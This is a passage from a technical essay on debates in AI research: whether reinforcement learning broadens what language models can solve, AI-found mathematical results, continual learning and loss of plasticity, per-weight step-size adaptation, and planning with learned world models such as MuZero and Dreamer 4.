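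Patel pressed Karpathy on this about two weeks later, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy*. He argued that the genome is far too small to record the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general machinery for solving problems. He added that the facts are probably holding the models back, because the models rely on them too much and do badly at anything unlike what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the machinery, which concedes a good part of Sutton's complaint.

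Karpathy also tried the alternative at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards were so rare that the agent made no progress by typing and clicking at random, and he now thinks the project came far too early. Companies today successfully train such agents on top of language models. The failure is evidence that starting from human text helps enormously, although an attempt from the 2010s is little guide to what would be possible with much more computing power.

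By 2026 Sutton was putting his view more mildly. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his "Bitter Lesson". They support it by turning enormous amounts of computation into ability, but they also violate it because that ability rests on human knowledge. He argued that this reliance will eventually hold the models back, since the internet is finite and the world is vastly bigger than what people have stored there, though this is still a forecast. He also said that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and that nobody will make future robots learn from scratch when they can copy an experienced one. His co-founder Khurram Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining, provided the model goes on learning afterwards. On the narrow question of whether starting from human data does harm, Oak Lab now seems closer to the language-model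 companies than to Silver.

### A hundred tries at one problem

Experiments can test part of this dispute. Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind on a single try. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so with 100 tries at each problem it will solve about 87% of them. If RL then raises its single-try success rate to 60%, the model has become far more useful, but it may not have learned to produce anything it couldn't produce before. To find out, researchers give both versions many tries at each problem and count the problems that each solves at least once.

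Training can reduce the number of problems a model solves at least once in many tries. For example, a pretrained model might succeed 2% of the time on each of 100 problems. After training, it might succeed 90% of the time on half of them and never on the others. The expected number solved in one try would rise from 2 to 45, while the expected number solved at least once in 100 tries would fall from about 87 to 50.

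In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained further with RL on mathematics. For programming and visual problems, they started from models that already followed instructions. In almost all their tests, the RL versions did better when each model had one try, but the original models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its RL version. In one training run, success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved in 256 tries kept falling.

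A model with hundreds of tries can guess a numerical answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the original model had solved, at least one of its correct answers came from valid reasoning. The results were the same for programming problems, which are nearly impossible to solve by luck.

Yue and colleagues also found that a smaller model could solve a wider range of problems after imitating the written reasoning of a stronger one, whereas trial and error narrowed the range in these experiments. This is the opposite of what Silver and Sutton expect the era of experience to bring. Yue and colleagues don't conclude that RL is incapable of more. They suggest that it may need larger scale, better exploration, or tasks in which the model acts over many turns.

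*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) examined what RL adds by comparing 20 released models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they came from. Where the original model often ran out of tokens, most of the difference came from whether the model finished within the limit, and giving the original more tokens closed most of that gap. Where tokens were plentiful, the RL version was right more often on problems the original could already solve. Problems the original had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL version had solved, and the difference held up for about five of them (3.5%). All the originals had learned to reason at length before this RL began, mostly by imitating stronger models, so RL may have had less left to add.

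In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 4 billion parameters. RL had raised its success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the answers, but inserted the RL version's choice wherever the two versions preferred different next tokens. These insertions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. So the original could write nearly everything in a good solution and mainly lacked a few decisions. But a few decisions can change a lot, just as a chess player with a grandmaster's advice on two moves in fifty would win many more games. Here, the answers also became almost twice as long.

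### When reinforcement learning does widen the range

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the best known, *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a mixture that included mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Yang's set includes a later model from the same line, ProRL v2. At the token limit used in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing its answers within the limit. But its training was not mainly on physics, and Liu and colleagues had found the clearest gains where the original model was weak.

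The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a model taken from the middle of pretraining, and the model then solved more school word problems, both in one try and in 32. When the same model first trained on worked solutions, RL only made it more reliable. *KARL* (2026) used RL to train an agent that answers questions by searching for information over many turns, the case Yue and colleagues had hoped for. After three rounds of RL, the agent scored higher in two tries than the original model did in 16. That is a big shift, but in Yue's experiments the original model often overtook the RL-trained one only after tens or hundreds of tries.

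Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models with up to 256 tries per problem. A model learns nothing through RL from a problem on which every attempt fails, so in each of three rounds they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, had a teacher write solutions to about twenty of them, trained the model on those solutions and then ran RL. Across five models, the share of problems solved in 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the originals, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The new versions solved 226 of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed every time, but failed on 38 that the originals had solved. The gain is large for so few worked solutions, but it came from adding more teaching by example, so it supports combining imitation with RL rather than using RL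 alone.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on nine million written games set in a toy world. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed, and after two failures a hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the games showed a player switching to the hammer at the right moment. When players switched in one decision in 23, RL taught the switch in nine out of ten runs that used small groups of attempts. When they switched in one in 232 or fewer, RL taught it in none of 90 runs and made the switch even rarer, because the key kept earning rewards.

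Then they gave RL four or eight times as much training at the one-in-232 level, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. Success depended on how many groups of attempts would contain at least one success with the hammer. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. If the switch were ten times rarer, an even chance would take about 40 times the original amount of training. So in this world, human data (or rather its stand-in) affects how much training each discovery takes rather than setting a fixed limit on what can be learned, though the training required can be far more than anyone will provide.

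The hammer example also shows how human data could hide an answer. An agent choosing between the two tools at random would pick the hammer half the time, while a model that had read the wrong games picked it less than once in 200. Silver would presumably see this as a small example of his argument. But the game lists the legal moves and lasts only a few steps. An agent that writes a proof by choosing at random almost never makes progress. Starting from human text improves its chances enormously, even if it makes a few unusual ideas harder to find.

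Whether a model "could already produce" an answer also depends on how many tries it gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough tries, even random tokens would contain a correct solution. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a pretrained model picks each one correctly half the time. It completes the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts. RL has only made it better at choosing steps it could already produce, but it can now prove something it would in practice never have proved before. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw a modest version of such transfer. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one type of obstacle during RL, but it learned to switch there anyway because it had learned the general habit of switching elsewhere.

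### Proofs that nobody had written

Discovery tests this more directly, since human text can't contain an answer that no human knows. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, was an early example of combining human data with learning from a system's own attempts. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. After learning from human proofs, it attempted millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and learned from those the checker accepted. It produced about a thousand proofs for every human one. For the hardest problems, it first practised on variants it had generated. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition.

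Human proofs were therefore about 0.1% of the total, but people had also written the problems that the system translated, and those problems determined what was worth practising. The olympiad problems had known solutions, so AlphaProof had not yet gone beyond what people knew.

In 2026 several systems that started from human data produced mathematical results that people had not. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test for being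 reversible near every point, then another such map undoes it everywhere. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with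 AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.

These results refute the claim that a system that starts from human text can't get beyond human knowledge. Silver and Sutton made that claim only about imitation, so the results don't refute their paper. One might still object that the models have only answered questions that people had asked. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model that knows only what people knew before 1901 can arrive at relativity, which would require something more like a new way of seeing a subject.

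The companies have disclosed little about how they trained these models. Because these are language models, their training began with human text, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use RL with automatic checks. But the companies don't appear to have said publicly how much RL they used, on which problems, or how much of it involved formal proofs. It is also unclear from the phrase "a single prompt" how long the model worked and how many attempts it made in parallel.

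Both camps can therefore claim the results. The language-model companies can point out that all these systems started from human text, and that no system without it has done anything comparable in mathematics. Silver and Sutton can reply that human text was already available, and that the discoveries came only after models began to practise against a checker, as they had recommended. Each camp is probably right about the factor it emphasizes. OpenAI could cheaply test part of this by giving the pre-RL version of its model the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computing, then counting how many it solves. No such comparison appears to be public.

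### Taking the human text away

That test would show what RL added to human text, but testing whether the text was needed would require varying the amount. Lean is well suited to this because its checker applies the same standard to a proof whoever wrote it. A laboratory could train a series of systems with equal total computing, one on all available human text, one on a tenth, one on a hundredth and one on none. Systems that used less computing for pretraining would use the remainder for more practice. All of them would then try to prove the same unseen statements, including some open problems. The main comparison would be how the number of proofs each system finds grows as its computing increases.

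If the system without text starts slowly but ends up ahead, human data limited what the other systems could learn, as Silver believes. In Go, AlphaGo Zero did end up well ahead of a similar program trained on human games. If all the systems reach the same level, the text only helped them get there sooner. If the system without text never proves anything interesting, Karpathy is right that learning needs something to start from.

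The last outcome is a real possibility, because the system without text would also have to find its own problems. Lean can express endless true statements like 4,817 + 226 = 5,043, but practising on those would teach the system nothing useful. In Go, an equally strong opponent kept the games at a suitable difficulty. In Lean, one part of the system would have to invent problems that the other part can solve only some of the time, and nothing guarantees that these would lead towards the mathematics people care about. The experiment would also be very expensive, and a company with a working language model has little reason to pay for it, though Silver's company does. But a win in Lean wouldn't end the argument, since Karpathy could say that formal mathematics is a closed world with perfect rules, as he said of Go.

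## Must an AI keep learning after it is deployed?

A language model usually stops learning once it is released, because its makers fix its weights. It can still use what it reads during a conversation, and many products keep notes from one conversation to the next. Sutton and Javed think this is no replacement for learning. AI companies can point out that models with fixed weights and good notes already complete some tasks that take a person a week.

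### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton set out their main argument, the "big world hypothesis", in a 2024 paper. For RL, the hypothesis is that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy or value function even with unlimited data. This version comes from the abstract of an earlier talk by Javed, in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023).

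In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said it is obvious that an AI cannot fully model the world, because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that the two largest AI systems could not fully model each other, since they would be equally complex. Bigger computers don't remove the problem, because the other agents get them too.

An agent in such a world has to approximate, and the best approximation depends on where it is. Suppose an agent can store only one number, its prediction. The right answer is 1 in some districts and −1 in others, and the agent alternates between the two kinds, spending 100 steps in each. The best fixed prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 at every step. A learner that corrects a third of its error at each step starts every district with an error of 2, but it adjusts quickly, and its squared error averages only about 0.07. This learner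 should keep learning even though the districts never change. Sutton and his colleagues call this continual adjustment "tracking".

Researchers have tried to make the big world hypothesis precise by limiting how much information an agent can hold. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* instead treats the agent as part of its environment, so the environment must have more capacity than the agent. This approach doesn't require choosing a limit, and the hypothesis still applies however large the agent becomes.

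### Does it follow that the weights must change?

The example supports a weaker conclusion than Sutton's. In a big world, something in the agent has to keep changing, but it could be the memory. A fixed rule that always repeats the last right answer is wrong only on the first step in each district, so its average squared error is 0.04, lower than the learner's. The rule adapts only by remembering one number. A frozen language model does something similar on a much larger scale when it reads the recent conversation before it answers.

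Javed grants that an agent can keep part of what it learns in its state, as context. But he objects that a language model learned before release how to use its context, and can't revise that method afterwards. The repeating rule works only because its designer knew that the answer stays the same for long stretches. In a district where the answer alternated between 1 and −1, the rule would be wrong at every step, and remembering more mistakes would not fix it.

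He illustrates this with people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. They have to rebuild a skill they had relied on all their lives, which is different from remembering a new fact.

A learning algorithm is itself a fixed rule, and the weights it adjusts are a form of memory. In principle, a frozen network with enough memory could run a learning algorithm inside that memory and rebuild any skill. Whether language models must keep updating their weights after deployment is therefore an empirical question. It depends on whether their memory is large and flexible enough, and on how often their work demands a skill that training didn't prepare them for.

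### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Engineers can't simply leave training switched on, because continued training harms ordinary networks in two ways. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge when it trains on something new. This happens because each weight serves many purposes. If a robot that has learned to grip cups gently now trains only on heavy boxes, every correction also shifts weights that it uses for cups, and the new data contains no cups to shift them back. Javed says that updating a whole model on one example at a time is very destructive to what it already knows.

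Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn anything new. Catastrophic forgetting is like a student losing French while learning Spanish, whereas loss of plasticity is like the student becoming unable to learn any new language. Fixing one problem may not help with the other, because a network that learned every new task perfectly could still forget each one by the next day.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

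The best-known evidence on plasticity comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote. They made a series of tasks by pairing 1,000 categories of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 pictures, showing it each one 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network has become worse at learning.

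On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and sometimes worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were still learning something, but their extra layers no longer helped.

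In another test, an 18-layer network was trained on pictures from 100 categories, introduced five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Forgetting could not explain this gap, because the network kept training on the old categories.

The worst failure was in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk using PPO, an algorithm also common in robotics and in training language models. Its average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode, although the friction of the floor had stayed the same. An agent's own improvement changes the data it sees, so it can lose plasticity even when its environment stays the same.

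In the failing networks, many units had become dormant (almost never active), and the others had become more alike. Adam, the most popular refinement of standard training, made the problem worse.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of them would cost too much, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. When they tested networks of different sizes on a handwritten-digit task, the smallest lost the most plasticity, though even the largest lost some. A model with a trillion weights might therefore train for much longer before losing much plasticity. Companies also train their models for a limited time, so the models may never reach that point.

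### Replacing the least useful units

Continual backpropagation is the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose. It trains a network in the usual way, but also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum is over the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 has a current contribution of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 has a current contribution of only 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. If these values persist, the algorithm will replace the second unit first.

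The replacement gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights start at zero so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Those zero weights would give it the lowest score, so the algorithm temporarily exempts it from replacement, for 100 updates in the ImageNet test. Replacements are rare. In the test with 100 categories, the algorithm replaced one of the 512 units in the last layer about every 200 updates.

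This method performed best on the picture pairs and removed the loss entirely in the 100-category test. The ant kept improving for all 50 million steps, but the researchers also had to add a small penalty on large weights, because without it the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

The paper's abstract says that only algorithms that keep adding randomness maintain plasticity indefinitely, but its results are less clear-cut. The penalty on large weights adds no randomness, yet on its own it kept a network improving for at least 5,000 picture tasks. It did less well with the ant, because the weights became too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. Loss of plasticity looks fairly easy to treat in networks of this size. But none of these tests measured forgetting, since the researchers either never returned to an old task or kept the old pictures in the training data.

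### A step size for every weight

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His proposed solution begins by giving every weight its own step size, so that a new example changes a few weights a lot and barely changes most others. Nobody could set millions of step sizes by hand, so the network has to learn them.

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm for this named IDBD. It applies to a learner that predicts a number y* as a weighted sum of its inputs. At every step, for each input i:

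δ = y* − Σ wᵢxᵢ

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ × δ × xᵢ × hᵢ

αᵢ = e^βᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ × δ × xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ × max(0, 1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢ × δ × xᵢ

The prediction error is δ, and αᵢ is the step size for weight wᵢ. The algorithm stores the logarithm of the step size, βᵢ, which keeps αᵢ positive. The trace hᵢ records recent changes to the weight, and θ sets how fast the step sizes themselves can change. A step size grows when a new correction points the same way as the recent ones, because the weight has been moving too slowly, and shrinks when the corrections keep reversing, because the weight has been fitting noise.

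Suppose a robot predicts how much charge it will use in the next minute, and the right answer is always 1. It has two inputs. The first shows that the robot is carrying a parcel and is always 1. The second comes from a flickering lamp and alternates between 1 and −1. Both weights start at 0, and both step sizes start at 0.1. I set θ to 1, which is high, to make the effect visible.

| Step | Lamp input | Error | Parcel step size | Lamp step size | Parcel weight | Lamp weight |
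|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.780 | 0.129 | 0.091 | 0.311 | 0.080 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.769 | 0.159 | 0.086 | 0.434 | 0.014 |

After the first step, both traces are 0.1. In the second step, the correction to the parcel weight is upward again, so its β rises by 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and its step size becomes 0.1 × e^0.1, or about 0.111. The lamp's input has changed sign, so its correction reverses and its step size falls to 0.090. After four steps, the parcel's step size is nearly twice the lamp's.

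Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, studied a similar problem over a million steps. The correct value of one weight is always 0, while that of the other may flip between 1 and −1 every 20 steps. The best step sizes are 0 for the first weight and about 0.33 for the second, and IDBD moved steadily towards them. RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, sets each step size by how large the recent corrections have been. Both inputs produce corrections of a similar size here, so RMSProp changed both step sizes by about the same amount and sometimes ended up further from the best values than it started.

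RMSProp can even adjust the step size in the wrong direction. Degris and colleagues also had a learner track a single drifting number through noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the number drifts by about σ per step, the best step size is (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2, which is 0.10 for a σ of 0.1 and 0.62 for a σ of 1. Faster drift requires a larger step size, but it also causes larger errors, and RMSProp reduces the step size when errors grow. IDBD stayed close to the best step size.

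### From weighted sums to deep networks

IDBD has a serious practical weakness. When Degris and colleagues made the flipping weights ten times smaller or ten times larger, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. An agent that runs unattended for years can't depend on an expert to retune θ whenever the scale of its inputs changes.

Sutton's derivation also covers only weighted sums, a limit that Oak Lab's extension to neural networks, NetworkIDBD, is meant to remove. According to The Next Web, Oak Lab argues that standard training adjusts all the network's parameters in response to every error and so learns noise, while NetworkIDBD gives credit only to signals that predict something. NetworkIDBD's success in a noisy stream is encouraging, but ignoring noise is easier than keeping an old skill while learning a new one, because the old skill, unlike noise, may be useful again.

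Some forgetting is desirable in an agent with limited capacity. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) presents a method that also learns how fast each weight should fade towards zero. In a test with 5 relevant and 15 irrelevant inputs, the average squared error was 3.63 with one step size for all the weights, 1.49 with IDBD, and 1.25 with both IDBD and learned fading. With learned fading alone, the weights on irrelevant inputs came to fade by about 90% per step and those on relevant inputs by about 2%, which gives the latter a memory of roughly 50 steps.

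In neural networks, Ramesh and colleagues applied this only to the last layer. One network had to identify 47 kinds of handwritten characters while the researchers shuffled the labels every 2,500 images. Over 2,000 rounds it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the best earlier method. But a well-chosen fixed rate of fading, also confined to the last layer, reached 80.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from confining the fading to the last layer, and the main benefit of learning the rate is that nobody has to find it by hand.

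A related difficulty is that a deep network tends to become unstable if it learns from each step of experience once and then discards it, which is called streaming learning. Most deep RL agents therefore store their experience and train on batches of it. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood fixed the instability mainly by rescaling the inputs and rewards, starting with most weights at zero, and shrinking any update that would overshoot. On simulated robots and Atari games, their agents needed about as much experience as agents that train on batches. This is good evidence that a deep network can learn in the way Oak Lab wants, but each agent learned only one task, so the results don't show that an agent could keep learning for a lifetime.

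### Remembering without changing the weights

Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital presented the companies' view to Sutton and Javed, in which the weights hold skills that every user needs and the context holds what is particular to one user. This works very well for many purposes. If a user mentions once that the tests have moved to another folder, the model can act on it immediately, whereas training the weights on that one sentence may have no effect or may damage something else the model has learned. An agent can also write notes at the end of a session and read them at the start of the next. Retrieval, which searches a store of documents for relevant passages, lets it keep an almost unlimited amount of information.

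Notes are also easier to control. A user can read them and delete a mistake, and a company can test one frozen model thoroughly before releasing it to everyone. If each customer's copy kept learning, it might drift from the version that passed the tests. Oak Lab hopes to build an agent that prevents such drift itself.

Some of the best support for memory comes from researchers in Alberta. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated world that takes little compute to run and in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. Agents lost plasticity in this world, and the known remedies helped, but giving agents a way to build up a state from what they had seen before helped most. Tang and colleagues complain that most earlier experiments added hidden changes to worlds that an agent could otherwise see completely, and rarely tested agents with memory. That may have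 made loss of plasticity look more important than it is. For example, if fruit ripens in a regular cycle, an agent without memory has to relearn where to go every season, while one with memory can recognise the season.

However, the Forager agents were still learning, so the result supports giving a learning agent a memory but only weakly supports freezing its weights.

Written memory also has limits. An agent that produces 100,000 tokens of work a day would fill a million-token context in ten days. After that it has to summarise, and the summary may leave out a detail that matters in month three. Retrieval keeps the detail, but the agent has to search for it at the right time. Notes also suit facts better than skills, since it is far easier to write down a cycling route than how to balance on a bicycle.

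### Updating a model after release

Companies can also retrain a released model from time to time. As Javed understands it, the code editor Cursor does this with its autocomplete model, collecting data from many users and then making one update from the whole batch. Such a large and varied batch makes forgetting less likely. Javed counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient form, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

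When the new data is narrow, forgetting can be severe. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Their own method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only the few most specific to the new facts. With this method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. They didn't use learned step sizes, but the result supports Sutton's idea that a new example should leave most of the network alone.

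Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to do less damage than imitation to a model's other abilities, and it also changes less of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that RL alters only about a fifth of a language model's weights.

Longer sequences of updates remain difficult. *STABLE* (2026) presents a method that automatically adjusts how strongly a model resists drifting away from what it has learned. Using LoRA on 100 image-recognition tasks in a row, the method finished with an average accuracy of about 73% and average forgetting of about 10%. Changing the step size of the controller that makes these adjustments by a factor of 60 moved accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the method is far less sensitive to tuning than IDBD. But it is still some way from solving forgetting, and a deployed agent's experience would not be divided into separate tasks.

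Sutton and Javed can't easily show that their own solution would work better. Javed says engineers could not just apply the new algorithms to an existing language model, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. They would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, which is an expensive way to test an idea that has worked mostly on small problems.

### Six months in one job

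Better benchmarks would help to settle this. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, object that the artificial worlds used to study continual learning change in unnatural ways and poorly represent a small agent in a big world. Shuffling the labels of handwritten characters 2,000 times can erode a network's ability to learn, but no job changes like that. METR's longest tasks are much more realistic, but they take a person only about a week and require little adaptation. Forager may come closest to a suitable benchmark, because one version produces an endless supply of new tasks. Current agents do poorly on it, but it is much simpler than an office.

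A decisive test would keep an agent in one changing workplace for months, and no public benchmark appears to do this. For example, a warehouse could give the same robot model to three teams with equal computing power. One would freeze the model's weights and let it keep notes, another would retrain it every week on data from all its robots, and the third would update each robot's weights at every step. The test should include changes that are easy to write down, such as a supplier's new delivery day, and some that are hard to describe, such as the pull of a trolley whose wheel is wearing out. It should also bring back an old procedure after months without use.

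At the end, the warehouse could give all the notes to a fresh copy of the original model and compare it with the robot that had kept learning. If the fresh copy did just as well, changing the weights would have added no benefit beyond the notes. If the learning robot was better with the trolley and still remembered the old procedure, Sutton would have a strong case. If it handled the trolley well but had forgotten the old procedure, it would have kept its plasticity, but the problem of forgetting would remain.

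The strongest competitor to an agent that learns on the job might be a frozen model that is regularly replaced. In six months, an AI company may release a new model trained from scratch on newer data, and a team using a frozen model could switch to it and keep its notes. To be the better choice in practice, the learning agent has to improve faster than companies replace their models.

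## Does planning require a separate learned world model?

An agent that keeps learning can keep correcting its model of the world, and Sutton wants it to plan with that model. He told Sequoia Capital that he knew of "no instances" of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample. AlphaGo and the theorem provers plan, but people supplied their models. The rules of Go determine what each move does to the board, and Lean determines what each step does to a proof.

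If he is right, the Alberta Plan and LeCun's programme both depend on an ability that nobody has demonstrated. The language-model companies mostly don't build a separate world model. They expect a large network to learn whatever model it needs. So even if agents can plan with learned models, engineers may not have to build one separately.

### Searching without the rules

The best-known counterexample is MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which Silver helped to build. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues kept AlphaZero's kind of search but replaced the rules of the game with three learned functions. The first turns the recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. The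 third takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. To look three moves ahead, the search applies the second function three times and then uses the third to evaluate the resulting state.

To train, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and runs its model through the next five actions. It adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the value estimates match how the game went, and the move probabilities match those the search produced. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed for these predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble the board.

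MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It received the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for positions within its search. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times the human score. The previous record holder, which had no model, scored about 19 times the human score and used nearly twice as much experience.

Planning mattered far more to MuZero in Go than in Atari. MuZero had trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, and when Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed it up to ten seconds in Go, it did as well as a search that used the exact rules. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves without searching. But search had helped it learn. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a version trained without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower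 score.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for these limits. The researchers trained MuZero on Atari Breakout and two simple control problems, and checked how well its model predicted the rewards of different ways of behaving. The predictions became less accurate as the behaviour differed more from that which had produced the training data. This is a problem for planning, which is meant to find better behaviour than before. MuZero's search reduces the problem by favouring moves that the policy already rates highly, for which the model is more accurate. The researchers suspect that the model mainly helps the network to represent good moves and values. This is plausible for Atari, but less so for Go, where MuZero's play kept improving as its search time increased a hundredfold.

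MuZero's model may also be of little use for a new goal, because it keeps only what helps to predict reward, value and good moves. A robot trained only to find its dock might keep no information about the parcels it passes. LeCun's models learn to predict a compact description of the future, which requires no reward, so they aren't tied to one reward.

### Practising inside a learned game

MuZero plans when it has to choose a move, whereas the Dreamer agents plan in the background, as Dyna does, by practising on imagined experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) applied background planning to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a randomly generated world. Their agent, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training and had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing it.

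Training had three phases. First, the model learned to predict each video frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Next, the agent learned to imitate the players and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the agent trained by reinforcement learning inside the model. Each simulated stretch of play started from a recorded moment, and a value function estimated the rewards that would follow it.

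An experienced Minecraft player needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that imitated the same players, but started from a pretrained model that handles text and images, made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 also performed better after practicing in imagination than after its imitation phase alone, especially on the hardest steps. It was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings.

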